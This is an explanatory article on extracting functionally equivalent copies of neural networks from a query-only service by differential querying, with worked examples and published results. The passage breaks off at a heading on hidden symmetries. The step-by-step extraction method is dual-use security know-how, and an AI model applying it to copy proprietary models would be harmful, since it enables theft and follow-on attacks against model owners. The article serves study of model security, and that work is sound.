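# Recovering functionally equivalent copies of neural networks by differential querying, and why the method suits intellectual-property theft poorly

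## What does it mean to copy a model through its answers?

Model extraction means reconstructing a machine-learning model by sending it inputs and reading its outputs, without being able to look inside it. The model usually runs as an online service. A customer might upload a photograph and receive the model's classification, while the model itself stays on the company's computers. Training such a model can take months and cost millions of dollars, so the owner has good reason to keep it there. Researchers call a model that can be queried but not inspected an oracle.

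The first attacks dealt with simple models. In 2005, Lowd and Meek reverse-engineered linear classifiers of the kind used in spam filters, and in 2016 Tramèr and colleagues extracted models from deployed commercial services (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, *Navigating the Deep*, 2025). Most attacks on neural networks since then have trained a new model on the original model's answers. In differential querying, the attacker instead sends inputs that differ slightly and computes the original's parameters from the differences between its answers. When this succeeds, the result is a functionally equivalent copy, a model that gives the same output as the original on every possible input.

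### A network small enough to write down

A neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers in it. Here is one with two inputs, x₁ and x₂:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 4)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 3x₂ + 1)

f(x) = 3h₁ − 2h₂ + 1

The multipliers (2, 1, 1, −3, 3, −2) are the weights and the added constants (−4, 1, 1) are the biases. ReLU is the function max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For the input (3, 1), the two bracketed sums are 3 and 1, and the output is 9 − 2 + 1 = 8. For (1, 1), both sums are −1, so h₁ and h₂ are zero and the output is 1.

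h₁ and h₂ are neurons, and together they form a layer. A network's architecture is how many layers it has, how many neurons each layer contains, and which function follows each sum. People choose the architecture, and training then sets the nine numbers. Specialists would write this architecture as 2-2-1, for two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. A large network has the same kinds of parts, but many more of them.

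Because the formula uses ReLU, its output plotted over the two inputs is a surface of flat pieces that meet along straight creases. Along each crease, one neuron's sum is zero. Inputs on a crease are called critical points, and differential querying depends on finding them.

Suppose the network answers "yes" when its output is above zero and "no" otherwise. The raw output is then a logit, a score that has not yet been turned into a probability or a label. A customer who sees only the label gets "yes" for both (3, 1) and (1, 1), and can't tell that one scored 8 and the other 1.

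With more classes there is one logit for each. Say a model sorts photographs into dog, cat and horse, and one photograph produces the logits 2, 1 and −1. A function called softmax exponentiates each logit and divides by the total, which gives probabilities of about 70.5, 25.9 and 3.5 per cent. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish five levels of query access, according to how much of this the service returns:

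| Level of access | Reply to the photograph |
|---|---|
| Label only ("hard-label") | dog |
| Label and score | dog 70.5% |
| Top scores (here, two) | dog 70.5%, cat 25.9% |
| All scores | dog 70.5%, cat 25.9%, horse 3.5% |
| Logits | 2, 1, −1 |

Even the full list of probabilities contains slightly less information than the logits, because adding the same number to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged.

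### Four goals

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "copying" the oracle. One is exact extraction, which would recover the same architecture with the same weights. They call this goal "a strawman" because many different sets of weights produce identical outputs, so no query can tell them apart.

Functionally equivalent extraction aims to produce a copy Ô of the oracle O such that Ô(x) = O(x) for every input x, even if their weights differ. Inputs and outputs alone cannot establish a closer match.

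Fidelity is the probability that the copy Ô and the oracle O give the same label on inputs from a stated set, such as the photographs that customers send. Task accuracy is the probability that Ô gives the correct label, whether or not O does. An attacker who wants task accuracy uses the oracle as a source of labels and has no reason to reproduce its mistakes.

*In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) illustrates the conflict with a drawing of two classes of points, crosses and dots. A blue line marks the oracle's boundary between the classes and leaves two crosses and two dots on the wrong side. A green line at a slightly different angle classifies every point as the blue line does, including the four mistakes. It has perfect fidelity on these points but isn't functionally equivalent, because the two lines would classify a new point between them differently.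 An orange line classifies every point correctly, so it disagrees with the oracle only on the four points the oracle gets wrong.

If the drawing had forty points, the green line would have 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy, and the orange line 90% fidelity and 100% accuracy. No line could reach 100% on both. With two classes, a copy either repeats each of the oracle's mistakes, which lowers its accuracy, or corrects it, which lowers its fidelity. A copy can reach 100% on both only when the oracle makes no mistakes.

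Published work uses these terms loosely. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) uses "fidelity extraction" for a copy that matches the oracle on every input, which is functional equivalence as defined above. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) is looser still, describing a functionally equivalent model as one that "achieves similar performance at the prediction task", which is close to task accuracy. This confusion can make attacks hard to compare. Jagielski and colleagues could not compare the fidelity of their copies with that of copies from an earlier attack, which measured a processor's electromagnetic emissions, because the earlier work had reported only accuracy.

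### Two kinds of attacker

Which goal matters depends on what the copy is for. A thief wants to use the model, perhaps to stop paying for the service or to make money from a copy. That requires task accuracy, and the thief would prefer a copy without the oracle's mistakes. Jagielski and Papernot therefore argue that a thief would choose the orange line over the green one.

The other attacker wants to study the model in order to attack it later, which the literature calls reconnaissance. Someone who holds the weights can compute an adversarial example, an input altered just enough that the model misclassifies it, and then send that input to the original. This works best when the copy makes the same mistakes as the original. Jagielski and colleagues built adversarial examples on copies they had extracted from small image classifiers, and reported that the originals misclassified all of them.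 Privacy attacks also benefit from fidelity. To find out whether a particular record was in the training data, an attacker checks how confident the model is about that record, so the copy has to reproduce the original's confidence. A functionally equivalent copy also lets the attacker search the internal layers for personal attributes that the model was not meant to learn.

NIST also describes extraction as often a step toward other attacks. A thief could use a functionally equivalent copy, but would spend part of the effort reproducing the original model's errors, which the thief doesn't want.

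### Equality in finite arithmetic

Real computers cannot quite produce identical outputs on every input, because they store numbers in floating point, with a limited number of digits, and round after each operation. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) note that in the 16-bit format the closest number to 0.1 is 0.0999755859375, and the next number after 8 is 8.0078125. Adding 0.003 to 8 in that format therefore gives 8.

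This is awkward for an attacker who works from small differences. In 64-bit arithmetic the gaps are far narrower, but subtracting two nearly equal answers cancels their leading digits and leaves the rounding error as a larger share of what remains. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, found that the basic technique recovers first-layer weights to about twenty bits, an error of roughly one in a million. They therefore defined success with a tolerance. Two models f and g are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set S of inputs if, for x drawn from S,

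Pr[ |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

Here ε is the gap allowed between the outputs, and δ is the share of inputs on which the gap may be larger. A perfect copy is (0, 0)-equivalent. A copy of the 2-2-1 network whose final bias is 1.000001 instead of 1 would be off by 0.000001 everywhere, making it (0.000001, 0)-equivalent. A copy that lacked the neuron h₂ would be exactly right wherever h₂ is zero and wrong everywhere else, so its δ would depend on how much of S lies on h₂'s active side.

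The definition needs ε because of rounding, and δ mostly because equivalence is hard to check. Jagielski and colleagues proved that testing whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard even with both sets of weights in hand, so no known method is fast in every case. (NIST cites them for the claim that extraction itself is NP-hard, but the theorem is about testing equivalence.) They showed separately that extraction can take very many queries in the worst case, because a network can output zero on all but a tiny fraction of its inputs, and an attacker has to query an input in that fraction to learn anything about it. With 256 possible values per input feature, such a network with one hidden layer of thirty neurons could require on the order of 10²⁴ queries. Trained networks are rarely like this, but any claim of efficient extraction rests on the assumption that they are not.

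Carlini and colleagues ran the original and the copy on a billion random inputs and recorded the largest difference between their outputs. For a network with about 100,000 parameters, it was 2^−26.4, or roughly one hundred-millionth. By comparing the true weights with the extracted ones, they also derived an upper bound, about three times as large, for all inputs in S. That comparison requires the original weights, so a real attacker can only test the copy on sampled inputs.

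The phrase "functionally equivalent" means little without specific numbers. For networks with eight hidden layers, Liu and colleagues report an error of at most 0.00036, relative to the size of the output, on 73% of the input space. That corresponds to a δ of 0.27, compared with one in a billion in the 2020 experiments. The choice of S also matters. Natural photographs are a tiny share of all possible grids of pixel values, so a copy tested on random grids could in principle meet a very small δ and still be wrong on every photograph, though nobody has reported such a case.

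### The usual assumptions

The 2020 attack rests on a set of conditions that later authors have mostly kept:

- The attacker knows the architecture, though none of the weights.
- The attacker may submit any input at all. That includes grids of numbers that no camera would produce, and steps much finer than the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file.
- The oracle returns its complete output, meaning the logits, with nothing rounded or withheld.
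- The oracle computes in 64-bit arithmetic.
- Every activation function (the function applied after each neuron's sum) is ReLU.

Carlini and colleagues also assumed, for convenience, that the network outputs a single number. They thought later work could relax many of these conditions, and called the use of ReLU the only fundamental one.

Later work has relaxed several of these assumptions. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues) recovers weights from labels alone, though still from ReLU networks. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues, 2026) relaxes even the fundamental assumption of ReLU activations, extending the approach to smooth functions such as GELU and the sigmoid, which bend only in a narrow region and are close to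 straight lines outside it. Its method can also identify the activation function when the attacker does not know it.

The need for high numerical precision has been harder to relax. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023), Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues assume infinitely precise arithmetic in their analysis. They found 64 bits sufficient for their experiments, but warn that considerably deeper networks may need more. Qaiss and colleagues say the query attacks do not apply to the larger, 16-bit image networks they study.

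A further condition, usually unstated, is that the owner does nothing to defend the model. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states it explicitly, excluding query filtering, rate limits, deliberate noise in the outputs and access monitoring from its setting. This is a reasonable way to isolate a mathematical question, but it means that a successful extraction is evidence about what the outputs reveal, and much weaker evidence about what an attacker could take from a guarded service.

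### The comparison with a cipher

Carlini and colleagues argue that model extraction is "a cryptanalytic problem in disguise". A block cipher such as AES, the standard method for encrypting data, combines a message with a secret key to produce scrambled text. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker picks messages, sees how the cipher encrypts them, and tries to work out the key. Model extraction has the same form, with the network's input in place of the message and its weights in place of the key.

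Block ciphers and neural networks also have similar internal structures. A block cipher alternates linear mixing steps with small nonlinear functions called S-boxes, and a network alternates weighted sums with ReLUs. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues point out that in both, the nonlinear part is public and the linear part contains the secret. Differential cryptanalysis attacks a cipher by encrypting pairs of messages that differ slightly and following the difference through the rounds. Differential querying does the same to a network, recovering one layer at a time.

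The analogy also gave Carlini and colleagues a reason to expect success. Cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that withstand chosen-plaintext attacks, while the designers of neural networks aimed for accuracy and never tried to resist such attacks. Carlini and colleagues wrote that it would be "deeply surprising" if networks resisted them anyway. This reasoning doesn't prove that any particular network is vulnerable, but small networks have turned out to be.

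The comparison with breaking a cipher fails in several places, some of which Carlini and colleagues list. Cryptographers count a cipher as broken if someone can merely distinguish its output from random noise. Doing that to a classifier is trivial, and only the weights are worth having. A block cipher is also reversible, whereas an image classifier reduces hundreds or thousands of numbers to one or ten, so many inputs share an output. The biggest practical difference is that ciphers compute exactly on bits, while networks use rounded approximations to real numbers. Much of the ingenuity in the 2020 attack goes into keeping small errors from growing.

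Qaiss and colleagues identify further differences between ciphers and neural networks. A cipher spreads a small change in the message across the whole output and keeps its data looking random, while a network spreads changes weakly and discards variation as the computation proceeds. Rounding can also make two different candidate weights produce the same number. In their simulations, recovering an AES key took fewer than ten noise-free measurements, while attacks on even simple networks could take more than 150,000. Those are measurements of a device's power consumption, so the figures don't directly measure how many queries an attacker needs. Rounding is also a problem for query attacks, and Abad and colleagues describe it as a potentially significant source of error.

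An attacker copying a network can tolerate small errors in the weights because the copy will still give nearly the right answers, whereas a cipher key with a single wrong bit decrypts nothing. In the same simulations, making a copy about as accurate as the original took orders of magnitude fewer measurements than recovering the exact weights.

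## How do pairs of queries reveal the weights of a small network?

A model with no hidden layer is a single weighted sum, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, and one pair of queries reveals each weight. The attacker queries some input, raises its first feature by 1 and queries again. The rest of the sum stays the same, so subtracting the first output from the second gives w₁. A model with d features takes d + 1 queries, because every pair can share the same starting input. Carlini and colleagues treat this as the base case of their attack. The method fails when there is a hidden layer, because changing one feature then changes many neurons at once. Most of the attack consists of isolating one neuron so that the same subtraction works.

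Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, showed how to find the weights of a linear classifier from its labels alone, such as "spam" or "not spam". Suppose a filter flags a message when 2x₁ − x₂ > 1, where x₁ and x₂ measure two features of the message. The attacker starts with a message the filter flags, (1, 0), and one it lets through, (0, 0). The messages differ only in x₁, which is higher in the flagged one, so x₁ must have a positive weight. Multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number changes no label, so the attacker can set this weight to 1.

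Next the attacker repeatedly halves the gap between the two messages, which locates the boundary at x₁ = 0.5. The attacker then lowers x₁ by 1, to (−0.5, 0), and varies x₂ until the label flips at x₂ = −2. Lowering x₂ by 2 offsets lowering x₁ by 1, so the weight of x₂ is −0.5. The recovered rule, x₁ − 0.5x₂ > 0.5, flags exactly the same messages as the original.

Lowd and Meek sought the filter's weights to find the smallest change that would get a spam message past it, not to own a copy. Their method for finding the weights also requires features that can vary continuously. They proved that when features can only be present or absent, like words in an email, determining whether a given feature can ever change the label is NP-complete.

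### Finding the creases

Here is a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

f(x) = 3 ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1) + 0.5

The first neuron is A and the second is B. A's sum is positive for exactly the messages that the spam filter flagged. The attacker knows the network's architecture but none of its parameters, and sees only f.

The attack begins with a search along a straight line through the input space. Take the line (t, 0), on which x₂ stays at zero. A's sum is 2t − 1 and B's is t + 1, so A switches on at t = 0.5 and B at t = −1. The output has three straight pieces:

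| Range of t | Active neurons | f(t, 0) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| below −1 | none | 0.5 | 0 |
| −1 to 0.5 | B | −t − 0.5 | −1 |
| above 0.5 | A and B | 5t − 3.5 | 5 |

Without this table, the attacker can still measure the slope anywhere on the line by querying two nearby points and dividing the change in output by the distance between them. If the slopes at two places differ, at least one crease lies between them.

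In a larger network the attacker picks a random line. Every neuron's sum is a straight-line function of t, so the line crosses each neuron's crease exactly once, unless the two are parallel. Some crossings may be far away, so Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, calculated how far the search has to go for networks without biases. The chance that a given neuron's crossing lies beyond t = ±l is at most 2/(πl). If the search runs from t = −h² to t = h², where h is the number of hidden neurons, the chance of missing at least one crossing is below half a per cent for 128 neurons.

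Milli and colleagues located each crease by binary search. Each round halves the interval, which adds one binary digit of precision, so twenty binary digits take about twenty rounds. Jagielski and colleagues found a faster method for intervals that contain a single crease. The output over such an interval consists of two straight segments. Two queries near each end determine both segments, and the crease is where they meet.

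Between t = 0 and t = 1, for instance, the output starts at −0.5 with slope −1 and ends at 1.5 with slope 5. The left segment, −0.5 − t, meets the right one, 5t − 3.5, at t = 0.5, where both equal −1. A fifth query confirms that f(0.5, 0) = −1, so (0.5, 0) is a critical point.

The fifth query is meant to catch intervals that contain more than one crease, and Jagielski and colleagues thought it unlikely that such an interval would pass. Whether one passes depends on how the slope changes at each crease. If the slope increases at both creases, the extended end segments meet between the creases and below the actual output, so the interval fails the check. In this network, the slope falls at B's crease and rises at A's. On the interval from −2 to 1, the end segments are 0.5 and 5t − 3.5. They meet at t = 0.8 with a predicted value of 0.5, which matches f(0.8, 0), so the interval passes even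 though there is no crease at 0.8. The attacker would discover the mistake at the next step, because the slope is 5 on both sides of that point.

### Why the other neurons cancel

Any network with one hidden layer and one output has the form

f(x) = Σₖ cₖ ReLU(wₖ·x + bₖ) + c₀

where wₖ is the list of weights going into neuron k, bₖ is its bias and cₖ is the weight on its output. The gradient of f is the list of its slopes, one for each input feature. An active neuron passes its sum through unchanged and so adds cₖwₖ to the gradient. An inactive one adds nothing. Away from the creases, then,

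∇f(x) = Σₖ cₖ sₖ(x) wₖ

where sₖ(x) is 1 if neuron k is active at x and 0 if it isn't.

Now take a critical point of one neuron, j, and two points close to it on either side of the crease, x⁺ on the active side and x⁻ on the inactive side. Subtracting the gradients gives

∇f(x⁺) − ∇f(x⁻) = Σₖ cₖ [sₖ(x⁺) − sₖ(x⁻)] wₖ = cⱼwⱼ

For every neuron except j, the bracket is either 1 − 1 or 0 − 0. These neurons contribute the same amount to the gradient on both sides, so the subtraction removes their contributions, however large. For neuron j the bracket is 1 − 0, which leaves its incoming weights multiplied by its outgoing weight.

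In the example, the attacker can measure both gradients near (0.5, 0) with six queries, using steps of 0.1:

| Starting point | f there | After a step in x₁ | After a step in x₂ | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | −0.4 | (5, −4) |
| (0.3, 0) | −0.8 | −0.9 | −0.9 | (−1, −1) |

Neuron B is active at both points and contributes (−1, −1) to both gradients. The gradients differ by (6, −3), which is A's weights (2, −1) multiplied by its outgoing weight, 3.

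The attacker sees only the product of the outgoing weight and the incoming weights, and can't factor it, since 3 × (2, −1) and 6 × (1, −0.5) both give (6, −3). The ratio between the incoming weights is the same in both cases, so the attacker divides the product by its first entry and records (1, −0.5). This is the neuron's signature, its incoming weights up to one unknown non-zero factor. Fixing the first incoming weight at 1 makes the outgoing weight 6. The network still computes the same function, so queries can never reveal which weights the original used.

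The neuron's sum is zero at the critical point, which determines the bias. For the row (1, −0.5) and the point (0.5, 0), 1 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0 + b = 0, so b = −0.5. Repeating the procedure at (−1, 0) gives gradients of (0, 0) and (−1, −1) on the two sides. B's signature is therefore (1, 1), and its bias is 1.

Jagielski and colleagues needed an extra measurement to find the ratios. They measured each feature's slope change by stepping both ways along that feature's axis. Raising x₁ switches A on, but raising x₂ switches it off, so the two measurements are 6 and 3 and the minus sign is lost. To recover the relative sign, they also measured the slope change along the diagonal, raising both features together. It would be 9 if the weights had the same sign, and it is 3 because they partly cancel. Carlini and colleagues avoided the extra measurement by taking all the slopes at the same two points,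 as in the table.

This works only if no other neuron switches between the two points. At (0.5, 0) B's sum is 1.5, so steps of a few tenths are safe. If the attacker had measured the second gradient at (−1.2, 0), where B is inactive, the difference would have been (5, −4), which mixes the two neurons. The line (0, t) would also have been an unlucky choice, because it crosses both creases at (0, −1). Milli and colleagues proved that a random line is very unlikely to cross two creases so close together that the attacker can't separate them, as long as no two neurons have nearly parallel weights.

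Shorter steps keep other neurons out of the measurement, but they magnify rounding errors. Abad and colleagues show that rounding changes the slope by at most 2η/L, where η is the maximum error in each answer and L is the distance between the two queries. With answers accurate to 10⁻¹⁶ and a step of one millionth, that is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. A classifier for ten digits returns ten logits per query, and the gradient of each logit jumps by a multiple of the same row. Abad and colleagues combine all ten into a single estimate without extra queries, using information that earlier attacks discarded. In their tests on networks with 784 inputs and 8 or 32 hidden neurons, this recovered the parameters more accurately, particularly in 32-bit arithmetic.

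### Which side is active?

One thing is still missing. The attacker knows where A's crease is but not on which side of it A is active, and no measurement near the crease can settle that. The reason is an identity:

ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z

If z is positive, the left side is z − 0. If z is negative, it is 0 − (−z), which is again z. Applied to neuron A, it gives

3 ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1) = 3 ReLU(−2x₁ + x₂ + 1) + 6x₁ − 3x₂ − 3

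The neuron on the right is A's mirror image, active exactly where A is inactive. It has the same crease, and its gradient jumps by the same (6, −3) when the attacker crosses from left to right. The two neurons' outputs differ only by the plane 6x₁ − 3x₂ − 3. Its slope is the same everywhere, so it drops out of the gradient difference along with all the other neurons. An attacker who queries only near the crease can't tell A from its mirror image plus this plane, because the other neurons could account for the plane.

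Finding a neuron's sign is a different problem from the unknown factor in its signature. A positive factor can move into the outgoing weight without changing the network's output, but *Normal Alignment* (2026) explains that a negative one can't, because negating a neuron's weights and bias swaps its active and inactive sides. This problem didn't arise with Lowd and Meek's spam filter because its labels showed which side was which, whereas a hidden neuron has no label of its own.

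Sign recovery therefore needs inputs away from the original critical point, or at least steps in carefully chosen directions. The attacker raises and then lowers one neuron's sum while holding every other neuron's sum constant. The network's output changes in only one case, because an inactive neuron stays at zero however negative its sum becomes.

For the example network, the attacker first solves the two recovered crease equations, x₁ − 0.5x₂ = 0.5 and x₁ + x₂ = −1. The solution is (0, −1), the same point that made a bad place to measure a gradient, and there both sums are zero. A step of (1/3, −1/3) leaves x₁ + x₂ unchanged and so doesn't affect B. It raises A's recovered sum, x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5, from 0 to 0.5. Three queries decide the matter:

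- f(0, −1) = 0.5
- f(1/3, −4/3) = 3.5
- f(−1/3, −2/3) = 0.5

The output changes when A's recovered sum goes up and stays the same when it goes down, so the row (1, −0.5) has the right sign. If the output had changed when the sum went down instead, the attacker would have replaced the row with (−1, 0.5) and the bias with 0.5. For B, a step of (1/3, 2/3) raises B's sum by 1 without changing A's. The attacker finds f(1/3, −1/3) = −0.5 and f(−1/3, −5/3) = 0.5, so B's sign is right too.

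Jagielski and colleagues use the same three comparisons, starting from an input meant to set every neuron's sum to zero, though their printed equation for finding that input omits the biases. Carlini and colleagues start from the neuron's own critical point and hold the other sums at their values there, which accounts for the biases. Both versions need at least as many inputs as hidden neurons, and weights that are linearly independent, meaning that no neuron's row is a combination of the others. Otherwise it may be impossible to change one neuron's sum without changing another's. A network that reads 784-pixel images through 128 hidden neurons has more than enough inputs.

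Milli and colleagues had earlier handled the signs less directly. They put each recovered neuron into the copy twice, once in each orientation, and solved a system of 2h linear equations for the coefficients. The solution gives the wrong orientation of each neuron a coefficient of zero.

### Solving for the output layer

With both rows, biases and signs in hand, the attacker can compute the hidden layer's values for any input. The output is then an ordinary weighted sum of known quantities:

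f(x) = c₁ ReLU(x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5) + c₂ ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1) + c₀

Three unknowns remain, and the queries from the sign test already determine them. At (0, −1) both neurons are zero, so c₀ = 0.5. At (1/3, −4/3) the first neuron outputs 0.5 and the second outputs 0, so 0.5c₁ + 0.5 = 3.5 and c₁ = 6. At (1/3, −1/3) only the second neuron is on, with a value of 1, so c₂ + 0.5 = −0.5 and c₂ = −1. The copy is

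6 ReLU(x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1) + 0.5

and it equals the original for every x₁ and x₂, although three of its numbers differ from those in the original's A neuron and one from its outgoing weight.

Real measurements contain small errors, so an attacker would use more equations than unknowns and solve them by least squares, which finds the coefficients that minimize the total squared discrepancy. Jagielski and colleagues reuse the critical points for these equations, so recovering the last layer requires no additional queries.

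### From gradient queries to ordinary ones

Milli and colleagues worked out the core of this method for a different kind of service, one that explains its model's decisions. A common explanation for an image classifier is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered most, and the simplest saliency map is the gradient. An attacker who can see the gradient doesn't have to estimate slopes from pairs of queries, and for a linear model, a single gradient gives all the weights.

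For a network with one hidden layer of h neurons and no biases, they proved that on the order of h log h gradient queries are enough, with high probability, to recover a functionally equivalent copy. This count doesn't depend on the number of input features, because each gradient contains one number per feature. They also showed that the gradients can be estimated from ordinary outputs. Each estimate takes about d queries for d features, which raises the total to the order of dh log h.

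This was a theorem rather than a working attack, and the paper's experiments trained copies to match the gradients instead of using the exact algorithm. Jagielski and Papernot note that the algorithm assumes exact real-number arithmetic and fails in floating point. Jagielski and colleagues made it work in 64-bit arithmetic from ordinary outputs, using the faster crease search and the simpler sign test. They say it needs on the order of dh queries, which is the best possible up to a constant factor because the first layer alone has dh weights.

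### Results on handwritten digits

Jagielski and colleagues tried the attack on networks they had trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. They extracted five networks of each size and counted how often each copy and its original gave the same label on the 10,000 test images.

| Parameters | Queries | Same label |
|---|---|---|
| 12,500 | 2^17.2 (about 151,000) | 100% |
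| 25,000 | 2^18.2 (about 301,000) | 100% |
| 50,000 | 2^19.2 (about 602,000) | 100% |
| 100,000 | 2^20.2 (about 1.2 million) | 99.98% |

The attack takes close to twelve queries per parameter at every network size. At 100,000 parameters, the copy disagreed with the original on two images in 10,000. An earlier group had copied a network by measuring a processor's emissions, with an average error of 0.0025 in the first layer's weights. The query attack reduced that error to 0.0000009 on a network of similar size.

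The attack does not use the training data, and it did about as well on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes. Copies of networks with fewer than 200,000 parameters agreed with the originals on every test image, and copies of larger networks agreed on more than 99%. But the originals classified only 29% to 46% of the photographs correctly, so there was little reason to steal them.

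Later attacks work on a wider range of networks than these early ones did. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026), for example, recovers narrow networks with four and six hidden layers from labels alone. The basic sequence is still in use. *Breaking TraintoDefend* (November 2026) describes an attacker who finds critical points, compares the slopes on either side, and then computes the bias on the same scale.

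### One bad weight in ten thousand

Agreement fell as the networks grew, which Jagielski and colleagues traced to errors in the slope measurements. About one measurement in 10,000 was badly wrong and left a noticeable error in a first-layer weight. At that rate, a network with 12,500 parameters would have about one bad weight, and one with 100,000 would have about ten.

An error in one weight can affect every input on which the neuron is active, because the attacker computes the neuron's bias from its weights. The weight itself connects one pixel to the neuron and has no effect on images in which that pixel is black, since its value is then zero, but the bias applies to every image. Suppose that in the example the attacker had found A's crease at (1, 1) and misread the weight of x₂ as −0.3 instead of −0.5. The bias would come out as −(1 − 0.3) = −0.7 instead of −0.5. At the input (2, 0),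 where x₂ is zero and the wrong weight has no direct effect, the copy would then give 5.3 where the original gives 6.5.

Jagielski and colleagues repaired most of the damage by training. They kept the extracted first-layer weights, added an adjustable correction to the biases, and fitted the corrections and the output layer together by gradient descent on the oracle's answers. Training a whole network this way doesn't produce a functionally equivalent copy, because too many parameters are free to vary, but here the extraction had already fixed most of them. Agreement on MNIST rose to 100% at 100,000 parameters and was 99.95% at 200,000 and 99.31% at 400,000, where the attack took about 4.8 million queries. They also mention a 128-neuron network on which training raised agreement from 80% to 99.75%. The 80% is hard to reconcile with the table's 99.98% average for MNIST networks of that width.

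A copy's labels can also match when its outputs are far off, because the label depends only on which logit is largest. Carlini and colleagues reran the earlier attack on two single-output MNIST networks and compared the copies' outputs with the originals' on random inputs. The copy's output could be off by about 9 for the network with 32 hidden neurons and by about 28 for the one with 128. The largest weight error in each copy was roughly 0.3, which is what a few failed slope measurements would produce. Their own attack reduced the largest weight error to about one billionth on both networks, but needed two to two and a half times as many queries.

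## Why can queries never reveal the exact weights or architecture?

The copy at the end of the worked example gives the same output as the original on every input, but four of its numbers are different. No number of queries or amount of computing power could have revealed the original numbers, because an attacker has only the outputs as evidence. If two different networks compute the same function, the attacker gets the same outputs from both, makes the same guess about both, and is wrong about at least one. At most, an attacker can identify the equivalence class (the set of all networks that compute the same function) by finding one member of it.

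A parameter symmetry is a change to a network's weights that leaves its outputs the same on every input. Jagielski and colleagues use three examples to show that exact extraction is impossible: reordering the neurons in a layer, rescaling a neuron's weights, and adding a neuron that never contributes to the output.

### Order, scale and dead neurons

All three are easy to check on the network from the worked example:

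f(x) = 3 ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1) + 0.5

Listing neuron B before neuron A gives

f(x) = −ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1) + 3 ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1) + 0.5

This is the same sum in a different order, but the first row of the hidden layer's stored weights is now (1, 1) instead of (2, −1). In a deeper network, the next layer's weights have to be reordered to match the neurons' new order.

For any positive c, ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z), because both sides equal cz when z is positive and zero otherwise. So a neuron can be rescaled by multiplying its incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weight by c, without changing the output. With c = 10, neuron A's term changes from 3 ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1) to 0.3 ReLU(20x₁ − 10x₂ − 10). At (1, 0), both terms equal 3.

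A dead neuron contributes nothing on any input. The simplest example is adding 0 × ReLU(5x₁ + 7x₂) to f. In a second hidden layer, a neuron can be dead even with a large outgoing weight. Suppose its sum is −h₁ − 2h₂ − 1, where h₁ and h₂ are ReLU outputs of the first layer. These outputs can't be negative, so the sum is at most −1 and the neuron always outputs zero.

These arguments assume exact arithmetic. On a real computer, reordering a sum or multiplying by 10 can change how the result rounds, so the last digits of an answer could in principle contain a trace of the original order and scale. Multiplying by 2 leaves no such trace because it changes only a floating-point number's exponent, unless the number becomes too large or small to store.

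The neurons in a layer of 128 can be ordered in 128! ways, or about 4 × 10²¹⁵. Two such layers can be ordered in about 10⁴³¹ ways. Each neuron's scale can also be any positive number. A network with 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and one output has 100,609 parameters. The free scales account for 128 of these, so an attacker has 100,481 independent numbers to find.

An attacker can settle both ambiguities by convention, for instance by scaling every row so that its first weight is 1 or −1 and then sorting the rows. Two networks that differ only in the order and scale of their rows then become identical.

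### Attention layers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have much more freedom of this kind. A transformer's attention layers compute how strongly each word should draw on every other word. The layer multiplies each word's vector by a matrix Q, which gives the word's "query" (unrelated to an attacker's queries), and by a matrix K, which gives its "key". The score for words i and j is the dot product of one's query and the other's key. With the words' vectors written as rows xᵢ and xⱼ,

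score = (xᵢQ)(xⱼK)ᵀ = xᵢQKᵀxⱼᵀ

Only the product QKᵀ affects the score. Take any invertible matrix P and replace Q with QP and K with K(P⁻¹)ᵀ. The new product is

QP · (K(P⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = QPP⁻¹Kᵀ = QKᵀ

Suppose P has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). A word's query of (1, 2) becomes (1, 3), and a word's key of (3, 1) becomes (2, 1). Their dot product was 3 + 2 = 5 and is now 2 + 3 = 5.

If queries and keys have 128 entries, P has 16,384 free numbers, compared with 128 free scales for a ReLU layer of the same width. In an ordinary layer, the ReLU comes between the incoming and outgoing weights, and the outgoing weights can't in general undo a mixing of neurons that happened before it. Nothing comes between Q and K in the basic design. Many models rotate queries and keys to encode each word's position, which leaves fewer choices of P. According to *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and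 Montúfar, 2026), researchers have only recently started to classify the symmetries of transformers. But even a perfect attack on the basic attention layer could recover only QKᵀ, not Q or K.

### Hidden symmetries

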